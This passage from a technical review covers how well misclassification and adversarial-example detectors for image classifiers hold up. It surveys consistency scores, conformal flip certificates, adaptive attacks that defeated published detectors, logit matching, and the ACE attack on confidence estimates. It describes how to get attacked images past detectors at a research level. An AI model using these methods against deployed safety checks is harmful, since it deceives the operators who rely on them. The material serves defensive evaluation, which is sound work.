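The study compared this score with the MSP on several groups of networks. The table gives the average AUROC for detecting misclassifications on ordinary test images. In the networks labelled "frozen", the weights learned on ImageNet stayed fixed and only a new final layer was trained on the task.

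| Networks | MSP | Consistency score | Label stability alone | Average over copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen convolutional networks | 87.6% | 81.9% | 70.0% | not tested |
| Frozen vision transformers | 89.1% | 85.5% | 70.7% | not tested |
| 14 networks trained fully on CIFAR-10 | 92.0% | 90.4% | 78.1% | 93.9% |
| 13 varied frozen networks on CIFAR-10 | 86.5% | 77.8% | 70.4% | 86.5% |

The consistency score was worse than the MSP in every group. On the frozen convolutional networks it was 5.7 points lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.3 to 7.3, and it took 8 to 15 times as long to compute. Changing the balance between S and D made almost no difference. Two of three other ways to measure the change in confidence improved the score slightly, but the best reached 83.3%, more than 4 points below the MSP.

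Label stability is a weak way to rank predictions because it leaves many of them tied. With six copies, it can take only seven values, and most predictions keep their label in all six. Among predictions with an MSP of at least 0.9, where a second score would be most useful, label stability had an AUROC of 50.8%, compared with 77.3% for the logit margin.

Averaging used different copies, mirrored or shifted by two pixels, and was the only one of these scores to beat the MSP. It beat the MSP on the networks trained fully on CIFAR-10 but only tied with it on the 13 frozen ones. The gain of 1.9 points fits the earlier results of Bahat and Shakhnarovich. Averaging uses the class probabilities from every copy, whereas label stability uses only a yes or a no from each.

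### Why flips add so little to the margin

A simple inequality explains much of the result. Let γ be the logit margin on the original image, and let Δ be the list of changes in the logits when the image is altered. The length of Δ, written ‖Δ‖, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Kalita and Singh call this the logit displacement and prove that the label can flip only if

γ ≤ √2 × ‖Δ‖

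The proof has three steps:

1. Suppose class b overtakes the predicted class a. The logit of a was at least γ above that of b, so the alteration must have closed a gap of at least γ. This means that Δ_b − Δ_a ≥ γ.
2. For any two numbers, (Δ_b − Δ_a)² ≤ 2(Δ_a² + Δ_b²), because the right side minus the left side is (Δ_a + Δ_b)², which cannot be negative.
3. The sum Δ_a² + Δ_b² includes only two of the classes, so it is at most ‖Δ‖². Combining the steps gives γ² ≤ 2‖Δ‖², and taking square roots gives the result.

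With logits of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for a third class, the margin is 1, so an alteration can flip the label only if the displacement is at least 1/√2, or about 0.71. Lowering the cat logit by 0.5 and raising the dog logit by 0.5 produces a tie with exactly that displacement, so the constant √2 can't be made smaller. A large displacement doesn't guarantee a flip, since adding 100 to every logit leaves the label unchanged.

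A flip therefore depends on the margin, which the operator already knows from the original image, and on how the logits move. Consistency can add information only if the logits tend to move differently for correct and wrong predictions that have the same original logits. If they move alike, no score that combines the original logits with label stability and the change in confidence can beat the best possible score from the original logits alone. The MSP is not necessarily that best score, so the theorem doesn't rule out beating it, and the experiments are also needed.

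To test this, Kalita and Singh sorted the images into ten groups with similar margins. Within these groups, the size of the displacement separated correct predictions from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 51.5%, close to chance. The images whose labels flipped mostly had small margins, so they already ranked as doubtful by margin alone.

### A guarantee against flips

The same inequality gives a way to certify, from one forward pass, that a prediction will probably survive the six alterations:

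1. Take a set of calibration images, which need no labels. Apply the six alterations to each and record √2 times its largest logit displacement.
2. Sort these values and find the threshold that about 95% of them do not exceed. With 1,000 images, this is the 951st smallest value.
3. Certify a new image if its logit margin is above the threshold.

The inequality means that a certified image can flip only if √2 times its displacement exceeds the threshold. For images from the same source as the calibration set, the probability of exceeding the threshold is at most 5%, so the probability that an image is certified and also flips is at most 5%. Setting a threshold from ranked calibration data in this way is called conformal prediction.

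The guarantee held in all 84 runs, and at most 0.3% of certified images flipped in any run. On average, the method certified 23.2% of images, and 98.9% of the certified predictions were correct, compared with 82.6% of the rest. The share of images certified ranged from 1.2% for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 to 63.5% for transformers on STL-10.

The 5% limit is a percentage of all images, not just the certified ones, so when only 1.2% of images receive a certificate, the limit holds even if all of their predictions flip. The observed flip rates are therefore more reassuring than the guarantee. The certificate is only a threshold on the logit margin, so it ranks predictions no better than the margin does. It also does not cover changes chosen by an attacker.

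### Stable predictions that are wrong

Consistency is least useful when a classifier makes the same mistake on every altered copy of an image. In one set of retinal scans, images showing deposits called drusen made up 8% of the training images but 25% of the test images. One network recognised only 12% of the drusen cases, and its wrong labels for them were as stable as its other predictions.

Kalita and Singh reproduced the effect on CIFAR-10 by removing 98% of the bird and cat images from the training data. The network then recognised birds and cats only 9% of the time, but the average label stability on those images was still 82%. It had learned to predict other animals instead, and mild alterations usually did not change those predictions.

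An operator who knows how common each class is in the new data can fix part of the problem without altered copies. Adding the logarithm of the ratio of a class's new share to its training share to that class's logit corrects for the change in class frequencies. Across the retinal networks, this raised the average recognition rate for drusen from 14% to 53%.

### Noise and feature squeezing

Consistency did help when the network's confidence on the original image was misleading. The 14 networks trained fully on CIFAR-10 were overconfident on noisy images, where their average confidence was 38 percentage points above their accuracy. On these images the consistency score beat the logit margin by 5 to 11 points of AUROC. Blurring was the most useful single alteration, with an AUROC of 87.8% against 75.3% for the margin. Blurring removes some of the noise, so a prediction that changes afterward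 probably depended on the noise.

This advantage is hard to use without knowing which kind of corruption to expect. On blurred images the consistency score was about 4 points worse than the margin, and over all 19 types of corruption it was slightly worse than the MSP. Kalita and Singh also trained a model to combine consistency with confidence. It gained 13 points on noisy images when its training data included labelled examples of the same noise, but only 0.9 points when it was trained only on clean images.

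*Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) had used a similar effect to detect adversarial examples. Its detector "squeezes" an image by reducing the number of colours or smoothing neighbouring pixels, which can erase an attacker's small changes. It then adds up the differences between the class probabilities before and after squeezing, and flags the image if the total is too large. Using several kinds of squeezing and taking the largest total covers more kinds of attack.

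Across attacks, the detector caught an average of 85% of successful adversarial examples on CIFAR-10, with false alarms on 5% of normal images, and 86% on ImageNet, with false alarms on 8%. But on CIFAR-10 it caught only 21% of the examples from a one-step gradient attack and 55% of those from a repeated version of that attack, which closely resembles projected gradient descent (PGD). Xu and colleagues suspect that these attacks changed the images too much for squeezing to undo. They also report that an attacker who knows about the squeezing can sometimes evade detection.

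### Detecting PGD attacks

Before running the experiment, Kalita and Singh predicted that consistency would beat the MSP on images altered by PGD. The table gives the AUROC of several scores for separating normal images from attacked ones at three perturbation budgets.

| Score | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 37.0% | 10.5% | 2.3% |
| Consistency score | 82.9% | 80.0% | 72.6% |
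| Mahalanobis distance | 72.3% | 80.0% | 87.5% |
| Movement of the internal features | 91.4% | 93.6% | 88.8% |

The MSP's AUROC is below 50% because PGD makes the network more confident in the wrong class than it usually is in the right one. The consistency score did much better in all 42 runs at every budget. At 2/255, its AUROC for detecting errors on a mixture of normal and attacked images was 87%, against 32% for the MSP.

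The detector in the last row did better than the consistency score. It uses the same six alterations but measures how far they move the features just before the final layer, instead of checking the label. An attacked image may keep its wrong label under a mild alteration while its features shift noticeably. The consistency score also weakened as the budget grew, probably because a larger change pushes the image too far into the wrong class for a slight blur to bring it back.

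### An attacker who knows about the check

These attacks did not account for the detector, so Kalita and Singh ran an adaptive attack on four of the networks. Its objective combined two aims, pushing the prediction away from the correct class and keeping the label and confidence steady under the six alterations. They varied the weight on the second aim. The table gives the results at a budget of 4/255.

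| Weight on stability | Attacks that change the prediction | Detecting attacked images, consistency (AUROC) | Ranking errors among attacked images, consistency (AUROC) | Ranking errors among attacked images, MSP (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 81% | 85% | 10% |
| Moderate | 70% | 67% | 87% | 23% |
| Heavy | 6% | 9% | 86% | 50% |

With a heavy weight, the detection AUROC was 9%, which means that the attacked images were more stable than normal ones and the score failed to detect tampering. But only 6% of these attacks changed the prediction, so most of the images that passed the check did not help the attacker. The pattern was the same at a budget of 8/255, with a detection AUROC of 5% and a success rate of 9%.

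The moderate weight is more worrying because the attack still changed 70% of the predictions and the detection AUROC fell to 67%. That AUROC covers both successful and failed attacks, so the detector may have done better on the successful ones. If it did no better than chance on the 30% that failed, its AUROC on the successful attacks must have been at least 74%, since 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 74% is about 67%. The study does not report how many wrong predictions would pass at a fixed threshold, which an operator needs to know.

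The results suggest that it is hard to fool the classifier while keeping its prediction stable, but testing one form of attack cannot establish this. The search starts from an image that the network usually classifies correctly and stably. To reach a wrong class, it has to cross a boundary where predictions are unstable, so a heavy weight on stability can keep it in the correct class. The 6% success rate may therefore reflect a poor search rather than a shortage of images that the network misclassifies stably. Kalita and Singh note that stronger attacks might overcome the trade-off, and they do not claim robustness.

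### Why RAT and the consistency study reached different results

RAT's gains are compatible with the consistency score's failure on ordinary images because the two studies measured different things. The consistency score applies the same mild alterations to every image and mostly measures whether the label stays the same. The robust radius measures how far an image can move in its most vulnerable direction before its label changes. Two images with the same margin can have very different radii, even if blurring and rotation change their logits by similar amounts. Kalita and Singh did not test movement in that direction on ordinary images, so their near-chance result among images with equal margins doesn't apply to the radius.

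The larger difference is that RAT retrains the classifier. For a WideResNet-28 with standard training on CIFAR-10, the radius had a better AUROC than the MSP (92.6% against 89.8%) but only a slightly better AURC (0.0041 against 0.0044, where lower is better). The MSP with a tuned temperature and input pre-processing had a better AURC than either, 0.0035. An operator who cannot retrain the network therefore has much less reason to use the radius. On ImageNet, the MSP was the better score even after retraining.

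Neither study tested the other's score, so the two scores have not been compared directly on the same networks. Yan and Weng also did not test images altered by an attacker. An attack that moves an image well past the boundary would give the wrong prediction a large radius, and a detector based on the radius would treat that prediction as trustworthy.

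## Adversarial inputs that make wrong predictions confident

An attacker who only wants to change the predicted class usually also defeats a confidence detector. Most attacks, including projected gradient descent (PGD), search for the image with the highest loss, −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class. The loss keeps rising long after the predicted class has changed. The table shows such a search starting from the earlier cat image with logits 2, 1 and 0.

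| Stage | Logits for cat, dog, fox | Prediction | MSP | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 2, 1, 0 | cat | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| Just past the boundary | 1.4, 1.6, 0 | dog | 0.49 | 0.90 |
| End of the search | 0, 5, 0 | dog | 0.99 | 5.01 |

The label changes after about a tenth of the total rise in the loss, but PGD doesn't stop there. It runs for a set number of steps, and only the perturbation budget limits how far it goes. Lowering the cat logit also raises the loss faster as the attack proceeds. The rate is 1 − p, where p is the predicted probability of cat, and it grows from 0.33 at the start to 0.59 just past the boundary and 0.99 at the end.

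With a threshold of 0.8, the system would have sent the original image to a person, but it accepts the attacked one. The attack also raised the logit margin from 1 to 5, so switching to another score based on the outputs doesn't help. This is why the maximum softmax probability (MSP) performed far worse than chance in Kalita and Singh's PGD tests.

### Attacks that stop at the boundary

Other attacks look for the smallest change that alters the label. DeepFool treats the network as roughly linear around the image and steps towards the nearest decision boundary. The resulting image is close to the middle row of the table, where the MSP of 0.49 is low enough for a detector to flag.

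A detector's reported score therefore depends heavily on the attack its developers chose. Aigrain and Detyniecki tested three detectors on the same CIFAR-10 network. The table gives the AUROC for separating normal images from successful attacks.

| Attack | MSP | TrustScore | Introspection-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative method (PGD without a random start) | 14.4% | 56.1% | 97.9% |
| One gradient step | 89.5% | 90.7% | 94.4% |
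| DeepFool | 95.0% | 91.0% | 89.0% |

Of the three detectors, the MSP is the best against DeepFool, whose images had an average MSP of 54%, and by far the worst against the iterative attack. Introspection-Net looks the most dependable, but it was trained on examples of all three attacks.

An attacker can aim for a confidence between the two extremes, so a detector that flags both unusually low and unusually high confidence would still miss an attack tuned to a typical value. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) uses an attack with a setting, κ, for how far the wrong class's logit should lead the next one. With κ at 0 the search stops at the boundary, and with κ at 5 it continues to a lead like the one in the last row of the first table. Higher confidence generally needs a larger change to the image. *Attack as Defense* (2021) proposes a detector based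 on how easily an attack can change an image's label again, and reports that high-confidence examples could get past it, but only with much more distortion.

### Detectors that failed once the attacker knew about them

Carlini and Wagner tested ten published detectors against three kinds of attacker: one unaware of the detector, one who knew everything about it, and one who knew its design but not its trained weights. Even against the unaware attacker, six did much worse than their developers had believed, because the original tests had used weak attacks. The attacker with full knowledge defeated all ten. On CIFAR-10, the altered images that got past the detectors looked the same as the originals.

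One of the ten detectors, by Jan Hendrik Metzen and colleagues, was a second network that took the outputs of the classifier's internal layers as input. It caught 99% of simple attacks. Against a stronger attack not designed to evade it, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81%, but it also flagged 28% of normal images. An attacker who knew the detector evaded it completely, with changes to the image about a third larger than those of the stronger attack.

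Another detector measured how close an image's features were to those of training images in the predicted class. In 80% of cases on CIFAR-10, the attacked image scored as more typical than the original. CANARY's feature score also relies on closeness to the predicted class, so the lack of adversarial tests in Shin and Kim's study is a serious gap.

Of the ten detectors Carlini and Wagner attacked, the most resistant came from Reuben Feinman and colleagues. It used Monte Carlo dropout and flagged images whose predictions varied from pass to pass. It appeared robust at first, catching 60% of the examples from an attack designed to fool both the classifier and the detector. Carlini and Wagner traced the failure to the attack's objective, whose values varied so widely that gradient descent worked poorly. They then searched for images that fooled many copies of the network at once, each with its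 own fixed set of units switched off, and 98% of these attacks succeeded. The changes to CIFAR-10 images had to be about five times larger than without the detector, but people still could not see them.

By 2020, most developers of defences were testing them with adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke all thirteen recent defences they examined, several of them detectors, without needing new attack techniques. Many of the developers' own attacks had used an objective that did not match the attacker's goal. Others had ignored part of the defence, such as its randomness, or relied on gradients that the defence had made useless.

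The detector in The Odds Are Odd adds random noise to an image and measures how far the predicted class's lead over the other classes shrinks. PGD examples start with an abnormally large lead, so it has further to fall. Examples from minimal attacks, which change the image as little as possible, start close to the decision boundary, where noise easily changes the label. The detector can therefore flag both kinds, and its developers reported catching 71% of attacks at a perturbation budget of 8/255. Their adaptive attack took the noise into account but kept PGD's usual objective, so it still produced abnormally large leads.

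Tramèr and colleagues searched for a small change to the attacked image that would make its logits match those of a normal image from another class. The attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught 17% of the examples. When the search also took the noise into account, the detector caught none.

Logit matching is a problem for every score computed only from the logits of one pass, including the MSP, DOCTOR and Introspection-Net, because such a score is the same for any two images with the same logits. An attacker can rarely match the logits exactly, and matching is harder on networks with adversarial training, but on an ordinary network the match was close enough for the attack to work. Logit matching would also be a useful test of Kalita and Singh's consistency score, since their adaptive attack pushed the prediction away from the correct class instead of trying to match a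 normal image's outputs.

A related detector by Hu and colleagues (2019) rejected an image if noise changed the model's prediction too much or if an attack needed too many steps to change the image's label. The second check was meant to catch overconfident examples. Tramèr and colleagues altered an image until the model made a very confident wrong prediction, then moved it back towards the original until it passed both checks. This attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to zero, and the detector caught none of the altered images.

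One defence failed less completely. Yin and colleagues had trained a separate detector for each class on attacked images, and their evaluation initially convinced Tramèr and colleagues. But the attack in that evaluation tried to raise the scores of all the wrong classes' detectors, although only the detector for the predicted class mattered. Correcting the attack's objective lowered the system's accuracy under attack from 30% to 11% in one version and from 55% to 37% in another, with false alarms on 5% of normal images. The second version still gave some protection, but less than ordinary adversarial training.

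### Testing against several attacks at once

If results depend so much on the attack, a fair test needs more than one. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends running many attacks and scoring each image by the one that does the most damage. Granese, Picot and colleagues (2022), in *MEAD*, apply the same principle to detectors:

1. Attack each normal image in several ways with the same budget.
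2. Discard the attempts that do not fool the classifier.
3. Count the image as detected only if the detector catches every remaining attempt.

Suppose a detector catches 90% of the examples from each of three attacks, and all the attacks succeed. Its score against an attacker who can try all three is still 90% if it misses the same images every time, but falls to 70% if it misses different images for each attack, because the attacker can then get past it on 30% of the images.

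The attacker's choice of objective alone can greatly affect a detector's accuracy. In a small experiment with two overlapping groups of points, Granese, Picot and colleagues attacked a classifier by maximising either the usual loss or Gini impurity, a measure of uncertainty closely related to DOCTOR's score. The loss attacks moved points into the wrong class's region, while the Gini attacks moved them to where the classifier was least certain. A detector trained on loss attacks was 71% accurate on a mix of normal points and points attacked that way, but 62% accurate when the attacked points came from Gini attacks. A detector trained on Gini attacks fell from 87% to 63% when tested on loss attacks. Training on both kinds gave 66% accuracy for loss attacks and 80% for Gini attacks.

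Several leading image detectors also did poorly under MEAD. Detectors trained on examples of attacks did about as well as those trained only on normal images, so training on one attack gave little protection against others. The attacks in MEAD don't use any knowledge of the detector, so a detector that did well there would still need to be tested against an adaptive attack.

### Why robust detection is about as hard as robust classification

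Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a detector robust to attacks up to a given distance can be turned into a classifier that never rejects an input and is robust up to half that distance. The result is surprising because rejecting a suspicious image seems easier than identifying what it shows.

Suppose a system combines a classifier with a detector and is robust on an image at distance ε. This means that it labels the original correctly and that, for every altered version within ε, it either gives the correct label or rejects the image. The new classifier receives an image that an attacker has changed by at most ε/2, and works as follows:

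1. Run the original system. If it accepts the image, return its label.
2. If it rejects the image, search all images within ε/2 of the received one for an image that the system accepts, and return that label.
3. If there is no such image, guess.

The search in step 2 always finds an image that the system accepts, because the system accepts the unaltered original, which is within ε/2 of the received image. If the search finds a different image first, that image is also within ε/2 of the received image, so it is at most ε from the original. The system is robust at that distance, so any label it gives the image is correct.

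With a budget of 8/255, for example, the new classifier would withstand changes of up to 4/255. If an attacker raised a red value from 120 to 124, the search would cover values from 120 to 128, all within 8 of the original. The same principle applies to error-correcting codes, which can correct half as many errors as they can detect.

The new classifier is far too slow to use, because step 2 requires searching a vast number of images and no efficient way to do this is known. But it needs no more training data than the detector did, and Tramèr argues that a lack of data, rather than of computing power, seems to limit robust classifiers. Adversarially trained classifiers can reach 100% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 training images and still do much worse on new ones. A detector that seems to imply a large advance in robust classification is therefore suspect.

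Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied the existence of robust classifiers far better than any known at the time. The table shows three. Some budgets limit the largest change to any pixel value, as before. Others limit the Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

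| Detector | Data | Accuracy the detector's results imply | Best known classifier at half the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, from Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 81% at 20/255 | 59% at 10/255 |
| Feature squeezing, from Xu and colleagues | ImageNet | 67% at length 1.0 | 54% at length 0.5 |
| A 2019 detector from Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 75% at length 2.9 | 30% at length 1.45 |

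Most of the 14 had faced only fixed attacks, so stronger attacks would probably have beaten them. In one case the perturbation budget was implausible because it was larger than the average distance between a handwritten digit and the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could have replaced one digit with another.

Tramèr's theorem does not prove that robust detectors are impossible. Robust classification is presumably possible, since people easily recognise slightly altered photographs. The theorem also does not rule out a fast detector that is robust at distance ε when no fast classifier is robust at ε/2, because the classifier it constructs is slow. The proof also requires a distance measure in which two steps of ε/2 never add up to more than ε. The usual measure for stickers and other patches, the number of neighbouring pixels they cover, does not have this property.

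Under the definition of robustness, rejecting a normal image is also an error. A detector can therefore catch every attack without contradicting the theorem if its operator tolerates enough false alarms.

### A certified detector from 2026

In *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker who has full access to the classifier and can change an image by a Euclidean length of at most ε. They require the detector to reject every such change that alters the label, and they accept false alarms as a result.

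The guarantee depends on the network's Lipschitz constant L, the largest factor by which it can magnify a change. If the image moves by a length of ε, the logits together move by at most Lε. Suppose an attack changes the label from cat to dog:

1. On the original, the cat logit is at least as high as the dog logit.
2. On the attacked image, the dog logit leads by at least the logit margin, so the attack must have shifted the gap between the two by at least that margin.
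3. The gap between two logits can shift by at most √2 times the movement of all the logits, which is the inequality behind Kalita and Singh's flip certificate. The margin of the wrong prediction is therefore at most √2 × L × ε.

If a network's logits have Lipschitz constant L in the ℓ2 norm, changing a correctly classified input by at most ε can produce a wrong prediction with a logit margin of at most √2Lε. Rejecting every prediction with a margin at or below this threshold therefore catches all such attacks, however the attacker searches for them. With L = 1 and ε = 0.5, the threshold is 0.71, too small for a very confident error. Ordinary networks have no useful limit of this kind, so a small change to the input can raise the wrong logit much further.

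On SortNet, a network designed to have a Lipschitz constant of 1, the certified detector caught every attack on CIFAR-10, but it also rejected 10.5% of normal images at ε = 0.1, 31.5% at 0.3 and 58.5% at 0.5. A change of length 0.5, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, alters each pixel value by only about 2/255.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues report that an existing rule, which rejects images whose certified radius is below ε, had a false-alarm rate of 86% at ε = 0.5. But under their definitions, the certified radius is the margin divided by √2 × L, which makes this rule the same as theirs. The difference in false-alarm rates must come from how they calculated the radius or set up the comparison, so it isn't evidence that their rule is better.

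For ordinary pretrained networks, they estimate L around each image by comparing it with altered versions. On ImageNet with ViT-B/16 and ε = 0.1, their main detector caught all the basic iterative method's attacks and falsely flagged 3.6% of normal images. A²D, a recent detector that measures how much an image must change before its label switches, caught 89.5% of the attacks and falsely flagged 11.2% of normal images. But a change of length 0.1, spread over a 224-by-224 image, averages less than a tenth of one brightness level per pixel value. At ε = 1.0, false alarms rose to 26.6%. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, they rose from 30% at ε = 0.1 to 94% at ε = 0.5.

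The local estimate also weakens the guarantee, which covers an attacked image only if the estimate is high enough for that image. Checking this requires the unaltered original, so an operator cannot tell whether the guarantee covers a new input. At ε = 0.1 on CIFAR-10, the guarantee covered 75% of ordinary attacks but only 8.5% of adaptive ones. A more careful estimate raised coverage of adaptive attacks to 77.5% but took more than twice as long to compute.

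The adaptive attack searched for the largest margin for a wrong class. It never got past the main detector on CIFAR-10, and did so in at most 0.9% of attempts on ImageNet. However, it did not target the estimate of L. An attacker might look for a wrong prediction around which the logits change slowly, which would lower the estimate and therefore the rejection threshold. Until someone tries this, the results on ordinary networks are much weaker evidence than the proof for SortNet.

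### Detecting an attack from a batch of inputs

Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, test whether a batch of recent inputs contains attacks, without trying to identify which inputs are attacks. Their detector compares the classifier's features for the batch with those for a set of trusted images, measuring how widely the features are spread and how they respond to random noise. To set a threshold, it repeatedly pools the two sets and splits them at random, which limits false alarms to 5% of clean batches.

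In 2017, Carlini and Wagner tried an earlier version of this test that compared the images themselves, and it could not detect their attack even with 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. USAD uses the classifier's features instead, and it detected every batch of ten PGD examples at a perturbation budget of 4/255. The strongest earlier method in the comparison detected 75% of them.

Zhou and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack that tried to fool the classifier while keeping the detector's measurements close to normal. Under this attack, USAD detected 82% of batches of ten and almost all batches of 20. The spread of the features was easier to disguise than the response to noise. On batches of ten, the detection rate fell from 100% to 19% for a test based only on the spread, and from 49% to 39% for one based on the response to noise.

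An attacker could also hide attacked images among normal ones. In batches of 50 with ordinary PGD examples, USAD detected 90% of the batches when 20 images were attacked, but only 35% when 10 were. Someone who needs just one wrong acceptance could send a single attacked image among many normal ones. A harmless change, such as a new camera, could trigger a false alarm. USAD is therefore useful for detecting a sustained attack, but it cannot determine whether a hospital should accept a particular scan.

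### What a credible robustness claim must include

The failures since 2017 suggest a minimum set of tests for any detector that its developers describe as robust:

1. The developers state how far an attacker may change the input, what the attacker knows, and whether the detector judges single inputs or batches. The budget must be too small to turn an image into a real example of another class.
2. They attack the classifier and the detector together, with an objective written for that detector. The attacks should include very confident errors, errors near the boundary, and errors whose logits or features match those of normal images. Standard tools are not enough. AutoAttack, a widely used set of automated attacks, only partly succeeded against two defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke completely.
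3. They check that the attack itself works. More steps and fresh starting points should make little difference to the result, and a very large budget should bring accuracy down to zero. If it doesn't, the search is failing.
4. They run several attacks on each image and count the image as protected only if none of them succeeds.
5. They report how many attacks end in an accepted wrong label at a fixed threshold, together with the share of normal images rejected. Carlini and Wagner suggest giving the detection rate at 1% false alarms.
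6. They compare the result with the best robust classifier at half the distance, and explain any large advantage.
7. They test on more than handwritten digits and release their code. One of the ten detectors from 2017 worked on digits only because attacks left faint marks on the black borders of the images, and the effect disappeared on CIFAR-10. The code for seven of the ten was unavailable, so Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild those detectors before they could test them.

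## Attacks that change the confidence and keep the predicted class

An attacker can defeat a misclassification detector without changing any of the classifier's predictions, by raising the confidence of wrong predictions and lowering the confidence of correct ones. The best-known attack of this kind is Galil and El-Yaniv's ACE (Attack on Confidence Estimation). Earlier researchers considered a similar attack on Dirichlet-based models, a family of networks designed to estimate their own uncertainty. Galil and El-Yaniv note that ACE extended the idea to the most common confidence scores.

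### Why accuracy monitoring misses them

A label-preserving confidence attack leaves every prediction the same, so checking accuracy on a labelled sample can't reveal it. The operator would need another measure, such as the error rate among accepted inputs or the share of inputs accepted. Errors among accepted inputs may only show up later. A lender, for example, learns the outcome only of the loans it makes, so it would see more defaults only after paying out the money.

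These attacks also work with smaller changes than ordinary ones. Suppose a correct prediction has a logit margin of 1.0 and a wrong one has a margin of 0.8. An attacker has to close the whole margin of 1.0 to change the correct prediction's label, but can reverse the two predictions' confidence ranking by lowering the larger margin and raising the smaller one by just over 0.1 each. Each additional pair reversed this way further degrades the detector, so even a weak attack has some effect.

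### How ACE works

For each image, ACE goes through four steps:

1. Check whether the classifier's label is correct.
2. Compute the gradient of the confidence in the predicted class, which shows how each pixel value affects it.
3. Move every pixel value slightly, in the direction that lowers the confidence if the label is correct and raises it if the label is wrong.
4. Run the classifier on the altered image. If the label has changed, discard the alteration and try a smaller one. If no alteration keeps the label, leave the image as it was.

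In one example, EfficientNet-B0 correctly labelled a picture of a tank with high confidence and mislabelled a picture of binoculars as a tank with low confidence. After the attack, it still labelled both as tanks but was more confident about the binoculars.

The table applies a fully successful attack to the earlier example of five predictions, with invented values for the maximum softmax probability (MSP).

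| Prediction | Correct? | MSP before | MSP after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| 2 | right | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 3 | wrong | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 4 | right | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 5 | wrong | 0.60 | 0.90 |

The attack leaves accuracy at 60%, but both errors now rank above all three correct predictions, so the AUROC falls from 5/6 to 0. The selective risk is now 1, 1, 0.667, 0.5 and 0.4 as the number of accepted predictions goes from one to five, and its mean (the AURC) rises from 0.197 to 0.713. With a threshold of 0.75, the system accepted three predictions before the attack, one of them wrong, and accepts two after it, both wrong.

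A much weaker attack that only raised the confidence of prediction 3 above that of prediction 2 would still lower the AUROC to 0.67 and raise the AURC to 0.297.

### Results on ImageNet

Galil and El-Yaniv tested ACE on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. The table gives the AURC for several systems. The budgets are for pixel values from 0 to 1, so 0.005 is about 1.3/255 and 0.05 is about 13/255. The last two columns, calculated from each system's error rate e, give the AURC of a random ranking, which is about e, and of a ranking that puts every error first, which is e × (1 − ln e).

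| System | No attack | Black-box, 0.005 | Black-box, 0.05 | White-box, 0.005 | Random ranking | Worst ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, MSP | 0.070 | 0.437 | 0.457 | 0.555 | 0.240 | 0.582 |
| Five ResNet-50s, averaged | 0.064 | 0.279 | 0.381 | 0.523 | 0.224 | 0.559 |
| EfficientNet-B0, MSP | 0.069 | 0.185 | 0.301 | 0.553 | 0.223 | 0.558 |
| MobileNetV2, MSP | 0.090 | 0.237 | 0.318 | 0.625 | 0.282 | 0.638 |
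| MobileNetV2, Monte Carlo dropout | 0.095 | 0.213 | 0.275 | 0.623 | 0.282 | 0.638 |

The white-box attack made the ranking of predictions by confidence almost as bad as possible on every system. Almost all of the attacked EfficientNet-B0's most confident 20% of predictions were wrong.

The black-box attack computed its gradients on ten other ResNet-50 networks, which gave it an advantage against the two ResNet-50 systems. At the smaller budget, those two were the only systems in the table that the attack made worse than random. When the attacker instead used networks of other types against the ResNet-50 ensemble, the ensemble's AURC at that budget was 0.182 rather than 0.279. At the larger budget, every system in the table except Monte Carlo dropout was worse than random.

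Galil and El-Yaniv also report that a white-box attack with a budget of 0.0005 raised the AURC of EfficientNet-B0 to 0.292. That budget is about an eighth of one brightness level. Ordinary image files store whole levels, so rounding would erase the change, and the result applies only to an attacker who can feed unrounded numbers to the network.

Ensembles resisted the attack better than single networks at this small budget. The AURC was 0.269 for one ResNet-50, 0.177 for an ensemble of three and 0.134 for an ensemble of ten. At a budget of 0.005, the advantage had almost disappeared, and the AURC was 0.555 for one network and 0.511 for ten.

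Monte Carlo dropout gave no real protection against the white-box attack. At the 0.005 budget, the most harmful method ignored dropout and raised or lowered the ordinary MSP from a single pass, for an AURC of 0.623. Attacking the dropout score directly did less harm, with an AURC of 0.588. In the black-box tests, 30 dropout passes protected no better than 10.

### SelectiveNet accepts nearly every error

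SelectiveNet learns a separate output, the selector, that determines whether it accepts each prediction. Galil and El-Yaniv tested two versions on CIFAR-10. The version built on VGG16 accepted 77.8% of images and misclassified 0.67% of those. A white-box attack on the selector raised this error rate to 7.72%, and an attack on the MSP raised it to 8.29%, even though the selector still determined which predictions were accepted.

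The classifier's accuracy was 93.54%, so it made about 646 errors in 10,000 images. If all 646 were among the 7,780 images the system accepted, the error rate among accepted images would be 8.30%. The attack on the MSP therefore made the system accept nearly all of the errors, compared with about 52 before the attack. The version built on ResNet-18 did no better. Its error rate among accepted images rose from 0.12% to 7.96%, and the maximum possible was 7.98%.

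These figures assume that the threshold is adjusted after the attack to keep coverage fixed. If the threshold stayed the same, the system would also reject many correct predictions whose confidence the attack had lowered, and the sudden fall in coverage might alert the operator. An attacker could avoid this by altering only the misclassified images. For a classifier with 93.54% accuracy, that would raise coverage by at most 6.5 percentage points.

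### What the attacker has to know

ACE's main limitation is that the attacker must know which predictions are wrong. Someone who plans to default on a loan knows the true answer for their own application, but an attacker who alters thousands of other people's inputs usually doesn't. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest using another accurate model to estimate the true labels. An attacker who wants to bankrupt a lender may not need them, since it could be enough to raise the confidence of every "approve" and lower that of every "decline".

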